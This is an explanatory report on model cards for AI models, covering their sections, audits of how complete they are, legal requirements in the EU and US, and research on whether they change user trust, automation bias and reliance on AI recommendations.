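# Model cards and their effects on user trust, automation bias and reliance on AI recommendations

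## What model cards are meant to do, and how trust and reliance are measured

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained AI model and describes its purpose, the data used to train and test it, how well it performs and where it fails. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format, at one to two pages, partly to reduce the use of models for jobs they do not suit. Regulators and researchers have since hoped that model cards would also raise trust in models that deserve it and stop people from following bad advice. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, says in draft guidance to manufacturers that using a model card "can increase user trust and understanding". It also expects transparency to reduce some misuse of a device's output, but warns that telling users about a serious clinical risk may not control that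 risk on its own.

The two hopes can conflict. Suppose a hospital buys a very accurate diagnostic model and its card reports that accuracy correctly. Doctors who read and believe the card will probably accept more of the model's recommendations. Some of the extra ones they accept will be wrong, since the card gives the same information for every patient. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that checks prescriptions, describes this as a general problem with accurate systems. Better software may reduce the total number of errors, but the clinicians who use it become less able to catch those that remain. A card that dwells on failures may instead make doctors warier of everything the model recommends, including the correct recommendations, which are far more numerous.

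Mitchell and colleagues expect model cards to benefit developers, software engineers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by its outputs. Their list does not include users who have a minute to accept or reject a single recommendation, and they did not quite promise that a card would improve individual decisions. They left the question of how different readers interpret and use the information to future research, and warned that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. Whether cards change decisions is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

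### Automation bias, trust and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The concept comes from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to errors of commission, such as when a doctor prescribes a wrong dose because the software suggested it, and errors of omission, such as when a doctor misses a dangerous drug combination because the software raised no alert.

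Most of the evidence concerns errors of commission, in which people follow wrong recommendations. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments and found that agreement with wrong recommendations was the most common measure of automation bias. This measure misses cases where the system failed to flag something it should have. People may find those errors harder to notice. Romeo and Conti cite experiments by Laura Matzen and colleagues in which people had more trouble noticing a target that the AI had missed than a false alarm.

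John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 paper gives the standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and *stated trust* is the trust people report there. *Reliance* is behaviour, specifically whether a person's decision follows the AI's recommendation.

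It would be convenient if stated trust predicted reliance well, because questionnaires are cheap. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and argue that trust ratings cannot stand in for behaviour. A person may rate a system highly merely because it agrees with them, and a person who distrusts a system may still have to use it. Several experiments bear this out:

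- In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study made up mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, and still accepted half of the wrong ones.
- Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated AI advice as lower in quality and relied on it anyway.
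- They also report that in a study of 223 dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variance in reliance.

So trust matters, but a card that raises trust scores by some amount could change decisions by a lot less, or hardly at all.

*Trust calibration* is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how well it performs. Someone who thinks a 75%-accurate model is right about three times in four has well-calibrated trust, and a card that states the accuracy might well produce it. But this person still does not know which quarter of the recommendations to reject. If they have no other way of telling, their best policy is to follow the model every time and so accept all its mistakes. *Appropriate reliance* is a more demanding standard, which requires following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Romeo and Conti treat proper calibration and appropriate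 reliance as the same thing, but it is better to keep them apart when judging model cards, because a card could plausibly deliver calibration without appropriate reliance.

### The usual experiment

In the usual experiment, participants judge a series of cases with the help of an AI's recommendations, and the researchers know the right answers. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example. In one of its two tasks, participants read seven facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and decided whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. A model with 76% accuracy supplied a prediction. Participants first practised on five cases without the AI, seeing the correct answer after each, and then judged 15 cases with it. Anyone who scored above 85% entered a raffle for a $1 bonus. To test a model card this way, researchers would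 show it to a randomly chosen group of participants and compare their decisions with everyone else's.

At its usual error rate, a 76%-accurate model gives fewer than four wrong recommendations in 15 cases. Each participant therefore has very few chances to show whether they can spot a mistake, so a study needs many participants to estimate how often people follow wrong advice.

Li and colleagues showed the prediction together with the case. Most researchers now ask participants for a first judgement, then show them the recommendation and let them revise, as in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) justifies this sequence on the grounds that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first judgement already matches the advice, because the participant would have given that answer anyway.

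Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also changes how they behave. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues in which participants who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement were more likely to go along with its errors. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the decide-first step as a way to stop people following wrong advice. Experiments that include this step therefore probably underestimate how often people follow wrong advice in workplaces where they see the recommendation and the case together.

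From the final decisions, researchers compute two rates. In the definitions that Li and colleagues use, these are:

$$\text{Overreliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the AI is wrong and the person follows it}}{\text{cases where the AI is wrong}}$$

$$\text{Underreliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the AI is right and the person rejects it}}{\text{cases where the AI is right}}$$

Lower is better for both. Other researchers use the same words for different fractions. Raees and Papangelis divide by the number of cases in which the person's first judgement disagreed with the AI, and they count overreliance only when a person abandons a correct first judgement for a wrong recommendation. Nine of their 22 studies report two other measures: *relative AI reliance*, the share of wrong first judgements that people correct after right advice, and *relative self-reliance*, the share of right first judgements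 that people keep after wrong advice. Knowing that a group scored 30% on one of these measures gives little information about how the same people would score on the others.

### A card that lowers overreliance and worsens decisions

The example below uses invented numbers, but the arithmetic applies to any study of this kind. An AI answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 75 right.

| | Without a card | With a card |
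| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, user follows it | 70 of 75 | 60 of 75 |
| AI wrong, user follows it | 18 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Overreliance | 72% | 60% |
| Underreliance | 7% | 20% |
| Agreement with the AI | 88% | 75% |
| Correct decisions | 77 | 70 |

Without the card, users decide 77 cases correctly, following right advice in 70 and overriding wrong advice in 7. With the card, they follow less of both the right and the wrong advice. Overreliance falls from 72% to 60%, which a researcher could truthfully report as a success. But users now decide only 70 cases correctly, 60 by following right advice and 10 by overriding wrong advice. That is worse than if they had accepted all the AI's advice, whereas without the card they did slightly better than the AI alone.

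The card made users more sceptical but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Before, they accepted 93% of right recommendations and 72% of wrong ones, a gap of 21 percentage points. Afterwards they accepted 80% and 60%, a gap of 20. In every 100 recommendations, they rejected about ten more right ones and only three more wrong ones. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, even an equal percentage-point drop in both acceptance rates would lose more correct decisions than it gained. To offset the ten lost, the card would have to cut overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations accepted, from 72% to 32%.

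Less agreement with an AI therefore does not necessarily mean better judgement. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow. In the example above, people who agree with the AI 75% of the time could make anywhere from 50 to 100 correct decisions.

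Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and sometimes they are not. If following a wrong recommendation did more than three and a third times the harm of rejecting a right one, the card in the example would be a net benefit after all. Readers can make that calculation for their own setting only if a study reports both rates, not just overreliance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two sources of loss by comparing people with two ideal decision-makers. The first makes the best possible use of all the available information. The second does the same but must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. The gap between the two ideal scores is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The remaining loss comes from poorly distinguishing good recommendations from bad ones. Where several levels of reliance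 produce almost equally good results, the framework assigns little loss to being some way off the best one.

### How common automation bias is

There is no single rate of automation bias. Romeo and Conti reviewed experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants, and did not pool the results. They probably could not have, because some studies measured agreement with wrong advice, others complete changes of answer, and others the weight people gave to the advice. One study of aircraft identification also supplied 9,000 of the participants. The review shows that the bias occurs in many fields, from health care to public administration, but not how often it occurs in ordinary work, because Romeo and Conti selected studies that were about automation bias or overreliance.

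The largest effects in the review come from medicine. In a study of 30 physicians reading electrocardiograms, a wrong automated diagnosis cut the accuracy of cardiology fellows from about 85% to 42%, and that of the other physicians from 86% to 27%. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a similar effect among 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. When the suggested category was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and, less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

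Those figures are not estimates for a working clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers in the mammography study simulated the AI. They made its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The readers therefore had some reason to trust the later suggestions.

At the other end, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% among medical experts who used AI support to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments. This rate is low compared with the mammography results partly because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right or already agreed with the expert. Of the 67 times the experts switched to agree with the AI, 38 were for the worse. Making an initial estimate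 of their own probably also kept the rate down.

Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who have an incentive to finish quickly, on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in. All four null results came from experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Effort seems to be part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. However, the mammography and electrocardiogram results make it hard to attribute all automation bias to careless crowd workers.

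Three of the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed found no automation bias. Participants in these studies, who included police officers and mental health practitioners, tended to accept recommendations that matched what they already thought and doubt the rest, which is closer to confirmation bias. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain people who voice doubts about the advice and follow it anyway, as Gaube's radiologists did. Both patterns probably exist, but nobody has yet measured how common each one is.

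Overreliance is not always the more common mistake. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes it as the most frequent error in earlier experiments. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Such a result can partly arise because an AI that is usually right gives people more opportunities to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Even so, a model card that mostly lists limitations could harm groups like these, whose main problem is that they already reject too much good advice.

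## What model cards document and how complete they are

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card with nine sections. Most describe the model and how its developers tested it, and only a small part of the card covers limitations. The researchers also wrote an example card for the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for websites. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed the classifier in 2017 to predict how likely people are to find a comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make others leave a discussion. Websites can use the scores to choose which comments human moderators check first.

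### The nine sections

| Section | What the toxicity card contains | A decision it could inform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model details | Developer, year and type of model | Whether the card matches the model in use |
| Intended use | Helping human moderators and giving feedback to commenters; not fully automated moderation or judgements about individuals | Whether to let the software delete comments on its own |
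| Factors | Terms for frequently attacked groups, covering sexual orientation, gender identity and race | Which comments need a closer look |
| Metrics | Pinned AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks comments | Whether the developer's idea of success suits the task |
| Evaluation data | Artificial sentences made by putting identity terms into templates | Whether the test resembles the website's own comments |
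| Training data | Proprietary, but includes comments from Wikipedia and the *New York Times* with labels from crowd workers | Whether the model has learned from similar language |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each identity term, for versions 1 and 5 | Which flags to doubt, and which version to use |
| Ethical considerations | The values behind the product; for privacy, the model ignores a commenter's history | Whether the product fits the website's policies |
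| Caveats and recommendations | The test sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments | Whether to run a local test first |

Whoever chooses or installs the software makes most of these decisions. A moderator checking one flagged comment needs information that distinguishes it from other comments, such as the kinds of comment on which the classifier does worse. Knowing what type of neural network produced the flag doesn't help, and neither does an overall performance figure, which is the same for every comment.

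Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that detects people, bags and faces in images, lists the conditions in which the model may fail. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) single it out for this in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. The conditions include objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, partly hidden objects, and photographs taken in dark lighting. A security guard could check an image for each of these.

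Developers cannot always fill in every section. When training data are a trade secret, as with the toxicity classifier, Mitchell and colleagues ask only for basic facts, such as how the data are distributed across groups. They also ask developers to name any factor that probably matters but could not be tested. Their other example, a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives results by age and gender and notes that skin type is missing because the public dataset had no labels for it. Without that note, a reader might assume from the lack of reported problems that the model works equally well on all skin types.

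### What an average hides

Mitchell and colleagues give results for two versions of the toxicity classifier. Version 1 did badly on several identity terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some early users had also found. The developers then worked to reduce the bias, and version 5 performed more evenly. An average over all comments would probably have hidden the fault, because most comments contain none of these words.

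Even a breakdown by group can miss this kind of bias if the developer chooses the wrong measure. The usual measure of how well a model ranks cases is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a toxicity classifier it equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score of a toxic comment} > \text{score of a harmless comment})$$

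A model that ranks every toxic comment above every harmless one has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a model gives harmless comments a score of 0.2 and toxic ones 0.5, but adds 0.4 whenever a comment contains the word "gay". Among comments with that word, toxic ones score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.6, so the AUC for the group is still 1. But a harmless comment with the word (0.6) scores higher than a toxic comment without it (0.5).

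The toxicity card uses pinned AUC, which is calculated for each group on a mixture of comments about that group and comments about other groups. If the four kinds of comment in the example are equally common, the AUC of the mixture is 0.75, which reveals the bias.

A moderator still cannot tell from a pinned AUC how many flagged comments are harmless. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) criticizes AUC in medicine on similar grounds, because it does not account for how common a condition is and does not help a doctor who has just received an alert decide what to do.

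What the moderator needs is the share of flags that are wrong, for each kind of comment. The numbers below are invented.

| | Flagged comments | Actually toxic | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments without the word "gay" | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Comments with the word "gay" | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All flagged comments | 1,100 | 720 | 65% |

A moderator who knows only the 65% figure and has no other way to judge does best by accepting every flag, and makes 720 correct decisions. One who knows the breakdown can reject the 100 flags on comments with the word "gay" and make 780 correct decisions. Overreliance falls from 100% to 79%, while underreliance rises only from 0% to 3%. In practice it would be better to read those 100 comments carefully, since some of the 20 toxic ones may be abuse of gay people. A card can therefore improve decisions about individual cases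 without explaining each one, as long as the model's errors cluster in a group that the user can recognise.

Mitchell and colleagues also want model cards to report results for combinations of characteristics. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for factory jobs were men.

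The smile detector has a similar problem. Its false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" classifications that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. For men as a whole, the noticeable error was missing real smiles. A user who saw only the results for men as a whole would expect missed smiles and might too readily believe the model when it classified an older man as smiling. Finer breakdowns leave fewer test cases in each group, so Mitchell and colleagues also ask for confidence intervals.

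### When the model changes and the card does not

If a website upgraded from version 1 of the toxicity classifier to version 5 but kept the old card, its moderators would keep doubting flags on comments with the word "gay", even though the new version wrongly flags fewer of them, and would reject good recommendations. If the website instead used version 1 with the version 5 card, they would trust flags that they ought to check.

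To prevent this, the template asks for the model's version, its date and how it differs from earlier versions. These details also let users connect a known bug to the version that has it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend updating the card with every release, but nothing in the format enforces this. Bhat and colleagues point out that developers keep improving their models, mostly with additional data, and see a serious risk that the documentation will no longer match the model.

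A lab study by Bhat and colleagues suggests that developers often miss contradictions between a model card and the model's code. The researchers gave a model's code and an incomplete card that contradicted it in three places to 16 people who had developed and shared models before. They invited the participants to make the documentation more accurate but did not mention the contradictions. During two tasks of about 20 minutes each, 13 participants fixed one contradiction and 3 fixed two. The participants were new to the model and short of time, so its original developers might do better.

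A card can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A hospital may start using the model on different patients, or clinicians may discover a weakness that the developers missed. Sendak and colleagues therefore want a new document for each setting that adopts a model, with performance figures from the local population. They also want a committee to approve it, much as hospital committees monitor the use of medicines. Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues (2026), in *AID-RT*, propose a card for AI in radiotherapy with a version number and list of changes separate from the model's.

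### Cards for different readers

Mitchell and colleagues wanted one document to serve everyone from engineers to people affected by a model's outputs, but later designers mostly chose a narrower audience.

In 2019, Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed FactSheets, which collect facts about how an AI model was created and deployed. They based the format on suppliers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard, so a FactSheet is mainly for customers buying an AI service. According to Bhat and colleagues, Richards and colleagues later argued that developers should consult a FactSheet's intended users before deciding what to include, and should record the facts at each stage of development.

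Sendak and colleagues designed the one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians who use a model's output in decisions about patients. The idea came from a project to predict, at admission, which patients were likely to die in hospital. The team had agreed to use the predictions for early conversations about goals of care and for palliative care. Then someone asked whether the same model could help decide who should go to intensive care.

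A team at Microsoft Research built a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as at lower risk of death. The data were correct, but these patients had died less often because doctors had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld the treatment that was keeping those patients alive.

The label gives the model's name, location and version, a summary, how it calculates risk, its performance, directions for use and warnings. The example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its warnings tell clinicians:

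- to use it only in settings where someone has evaluated it;
- not to use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis has developed;
- not to use it in intensive care without further evaluation;
- not to let it assign treatment automatically.

A doctor can check most of these for a particular patient in seconds, unlike a description of training data. Still, Sendak and colleagues offered the label as a starting point for discussion and wrote that it needed rigorous testing before anyone adopted it.

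The Coalition for Health AI, a US group that develops guidance on AI in medicine, published an Assurance Reporting Checklist in 2024. According to Barragán-Montero and colleagues, the checklist offers valuable guidance on every stage of a model's life, from development to monitoring, but it does not provide a structured document that companies and hospitals could adopt for routine use.

Their own radiotherapy card is much more detailed. A working group of 16 experts from 13 institutions agreed on 198 fields, 131 of them compulsory. The group kept most vendors out until the fourth of five review rounds so that clinicians and researchers could first decide what they wanted to know. The vendors then asked for changes to protect proprietary information, and the group made some details of the model's architecture optional but kept other items compulsory, including key facts about the scans in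 the training data. A completed card can easily exceed ten pages, which the group admits may overload readers. It suggests that future versions could start with the information each kind of user needs and keep the rest available underneath.

Google, where the format began, now describes its cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers and other more technical audiences" on its *Model Cards* page, and no longer writes them mainly for end users. Developers are supposed to use the cards to build applications that avoid a model's weaknesses or tell end users about them. A card can therefore affect an ordinary user's reliance only if a developer reads it and passes the relevant parts on.

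Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents called system cards with their major models. The system cards of 2025 and 2026 concentrate on capabilities and safety tests, and some run to more than a hundred pages. They can help a regulator or a company judge whether a model is safe to deploy, but they are less useful to an office worker deciding whether to believe a model's summary of a contract. A general-purpose model has no single task whose error rate a card could report.

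### How complete the cards are

The largest audit covers Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found that 32,111 (43%) had a card. These included most of the popular models, so they accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Someone who downloads a model is therefore likely to get a card, but it may contain very little, since the average length was 191 words. The audit's section headings follow Hugging Face's own guidelines and differ somewhat from the original nine.

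| Section | Filled in, all 32,111 cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly document how they built a model, which helps other developers reproduce it. Far fewer report how well the model works or where it fails, which users need to know to decide when to rely on it. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

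These figures probably overstate how complete the cards are, because Liang and colleagues used software that detected sections by keyword and counted them regardless of quality. When they analysed the text, they found that only 27.2% of the limitations sections discussed limitations of the model itself, which is fewer than one in 20 of all cards. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't help users tell good outputs from bad ones. The evaluation sections tended to report averages over a whole test set, a practice Mitchell and colleagues had hoped to change.

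A detailed model card can take about 40 minutes to write. A Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research spent about that long on each of 42 cards for popular models, written for an experiment on whether cards increase downloads. Software can also fill in some sections. Of the 639 cards that covered environmental impact, 542 had text that model-building software had apparently inserted automatically. Limitations seem harder to automate because someone has to discover them first.

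A newer review suggests that popular models had not improved much by 2025. In April of that year Mehraj, Cao and colleagues, in *AI Model Cards*, read 90 cards for popular models from four repositories, 50 of them from Hugging Face:

- 85 gave basic details of the model, and the other five were mostly empty.
- 69 covered intended use, though many explained how to run the model more than what to use it for.
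- 39 had information on training data, and 36 on evaluation.
- 38 stated limitations.
- 34 mentioned risks, but only 4 described any measure to reduce them.
- 18 covered the factors that affect performance and the metrics for measuring it.

The 42% that stated limitations is close to the 39% Liang and colleagues found two and a half years earlier among the 100 most downloaded models. The comparison is rough because Mehraj and colleagues included other repositories and read the cards themselves. Kaggle, which supplied 20 of the 90, had especially sparse cards.

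Completeness varies even among large developers. Nvidia's cards were among the most complete in the review, while Google's were inconsistent. Mehraj and colleagues found that Google's seven cards for Gemini models departed from its own template and gave less information than its three cards for Gemma models. Google may publish some of the missing details elsewhere, such as in its technical reports, but users would have to look for them.

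Before the lab study, Bhat and colleagues checked 132 model documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original proposal. Only four questions had an answer in more than half of the documents. Just 32% of the documents described uses to avoid, and fewer than 10% gave any measurements to support what they said about ethics. Company cards and cards on GitHub, a site for sharing software, tended to be more informative than those on Hugging Face. On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as GitHub documents that didn't mention model cards. Hugging Face puts the heading "Model Card" on any description a developer uploads, and the label alone does not seem to have improved the contents.

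Bhat and colleagues also give examples of sections that would pass an audit but still be of little use. One card described its model as a Dutch language model, which counted as describing its intended inputs, but did not indicate whether it would work on social media posts as well as on news. One company's ethics section stated that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but did not discuss other sources of bias. Of the 132 documents, 45 linked to an academic paper without summarising its key points.

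None of these audits measured whether the information was correct. Bhat and colleagues wanted to rate how well each document covered its subject, but their raters disagreed too much, so they recorded only whether the information was present. Barragán-Montero and colleagues cite a similar failure, in which six researchers scored ten radiotherapy papers with two standard checklists and agreed no more often than they would have by chance. The audits therefore give an upper limit on how many cards contain useful information, and the true number could be much lower.

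### Prompting developers to write more

Bhat and colleagues tested whether software could encourage developers to fill in the neglected sections. Their tool, DocML, displays the headings of a model card next to the developer's code. It explains what belongs under each heading, links to good examples, and points out empty sections when the developer exports the card. In the lab study, eight participants used DocML and eight worked without it. All 16 had learned about the model card proposal beforehand.

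Three of the eight people with DocML added material on ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity as inputs, while nobody in the other group did. This is weak evidence for the tool, because if three of the 16 had been going to write about ethics anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. The participants had also just heard about model cards, so the study could not show whether the prompts would work at other times. It does suggest that knowing about the format is not enough, since the eight people without the tool also knew about it and wrote mostly about the model's performance.

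### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require something close to a model card for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. Providers must supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance on particular groups of people. These instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, which might not show them to the employee who sees the recommendations. Providers must also design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

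The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Mehraj and colleagues found that none of their 90 cards declared compliance with any regulation. Medical software must already meet the EU's separate rules on medical devices, but Barragán-Montero and colleagues complain that neither set of rules gives clear standards for structuring the documentation.

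The United States is about to abolish a requirement to document predictive tools in health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers such a tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and its performance (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). ONC, the federal office that certifies the software, calls these its AI "model card" requirements, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). When ONC issued the original rule, Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to give access only to a limited set of identified users, so some doctors who saw an alert might not be able to see the information behind it.

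In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove the model card requirement as part of a wider deregulation that would have dropped 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule, issued on 26 October 2026, dropped only 14. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule still removed the model card requirement. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the changes take effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, so the requirement remains in force in early December 2026. Developers may still provide the information voluntarily after it ends.

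According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC cited model cards' lack of demonstrated clinical utility, along with the White House's policy of deregulating AI. This does not mean the cards were shown to be useless. The requirement had applied for less than a year when ONC made the proposal, so researchers had little time to find out whether the cards were useful.

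## Whether readers understand model cards

A model card can affect a decision only if someone opens it, reads the relevant part and understands it. Researchers have studied understanding in some detail, mostly by giving people a card and asking them about it. They know much less about whether people open model cards on their own.

### Whether people open and read cards

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often users open model cards. Download counts don't show this, because a developer can download a model from Hugging Face with a line of code and never visit its page. Liang and colleagues measured only downloads in their experiment with 42 new cards, so they could not tell whether anyone had read the cards.

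The limited evidence comes from interviews and a small survey. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) talked first to ten experts in fields such as AI ethics and language technology, and then to 20 analysts who used AI models at work. One expert observed that some people read all the documentation first while others turn to it only when they run into a problem, and wondered how many would read a whole card in advance at work. A card that people consult only after noticing a problem would be nearly useless against automation bias, because people who follow a wrong recommendation usually don't notice the error and so have no reason to look at the card.

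One of the analysts expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds if the right information was hard to find. At about 240 words a minute, a user could read 120 to 160 words in that time. The average Hugging Face card has 191 words, and the radiotherapy card described earlier can exceed ten pages. Anything a user needs for a decision should therefore probably be near the top.

For its 2022 survey *User Studies*, Hugging Face asked eight people, including two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, which sections of a model card they look at first. The section on bias, risks and limitations came second, but the ranking was close to the order in which the survey listed the sections, so some respondents may have gone down the list. They were also reporting their own habits, and what they do at work may differ.

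### Working out what the model does

All ten experts whom Crisan and colleagues interviewed doubted that an analyst without training in machine learning would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it. Three thought that even machine learning students struggle with terms such as precision and recall.

The researchers then tested this on the 20 analysts. They had excluded volunteers who never used such models and anyone with a university education in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Half of the analysts wrote code daily or weekly, and half rarely or never did. Even so, the study lists 11 of the 20 as having advanced or expert proficiency in machine learning or data science.

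Each analyst explored a real card from Hugging Face while thinking aloud. The model was a version of DistilBERT, a compact language model, that its developers had trained further for sentiment analysis, which here means classifying sentences as positive or negative. Almost half of the analysts could not work out from the card what the model did:

- Four took it for a general text classifier and could not predict what its outputs would be.
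- Two thought that the original DistilBERT did sentiment analysis as well.
- One thought the training dataset was the model.
- One did not give an answer.

Three more described the model correctly but were not confident about it, so at most nine of the 20 were both right and sure.

This failure is basic, because a user who does not know what a model is for cannot tell whether a reported weakness matters to their work. But the documentation here was probably harder to follow than most, because it was split between one card for the original DistilBERT and another for the sentiment version. A single card that plainly stated the model's purpose at the top might have done much better, and several experts and analysts asked for that.

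### What interaction added

Crisan and colleagues also built an interactive card for the same model. It opened with a short summary in plain language and hid the technical details until the reader asked for them. Charts showed performance for different groups, with a warning when a group had too few examples for a reliable result. One of the experts had thought that a model did well on a certain group before noticing how small the sample was. Analysts could also type in their own sentences, see how the model classified them, and record that they disagreed.

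Of the 20 analysts, 18 found the interactive card easier to read and understand than the standard one, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained of too much information. However, everyone saw the interactive card second, after a demonstration and after spending time on the same model, which must have accounted for some of the improvement. The analysts also knew they were giving their opinion of a new design to people who might have made it.

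Participants preferred the new card with or without its interactive parts because of its language, layout, warnings and definitions, all of which a developer could put in an ordinary card. The interactive parts mainly let analysts check the model for themselves. One liked being able to see whether it worked without "taking the word of the developer". This could plausibly help users judge when to rely on the model, since those who try sentences like the ones they deal with at work may discover which kinds it gets wrong. Crisan and colleagues did not test this, and the analysts had no decisions to make with the model's help.

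The eight people in the Hugging Face survey were less enthusiastic. Most found an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani, one of Crisan's co-authors, overwhelming, although a few really liked it. They described an ordinary card for another model as concise, complete and readable. Several suggested offering a basic card, with the interactive version added for more advanced readers. It is hard to say which reaction is more typical because the samples were so small and the participants so different.

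Neither of Crisan's cards did much to explain misuse and ethical risks. One analyst agreed that unintended uses were important but asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" Another took "bias" to be a technical term related to overfitting, in which a model learns its training data too closely, rather than a term for discrimination. The interactive card offered ready-made sentences about sensitive characteristics to encourage readers to look for unfair results, but most analysts preferred to write their own. Two objected to adding more guidance on ethics and safety because it could give readers a false sense of security.

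### Shorter cards and labels

A shorter card might help readers who have little time and find the standard one confusing. AI labels shorten it the most, summarising a model for non-experts in a format like that of food or appliance labels. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people a label based on the European Union's energy labels. It gave an image classification model an overall rating and colour-coded ratings for energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness. The interviewees then compared the label with the model's Hugging Face card, the original research paper and several other descriptions.

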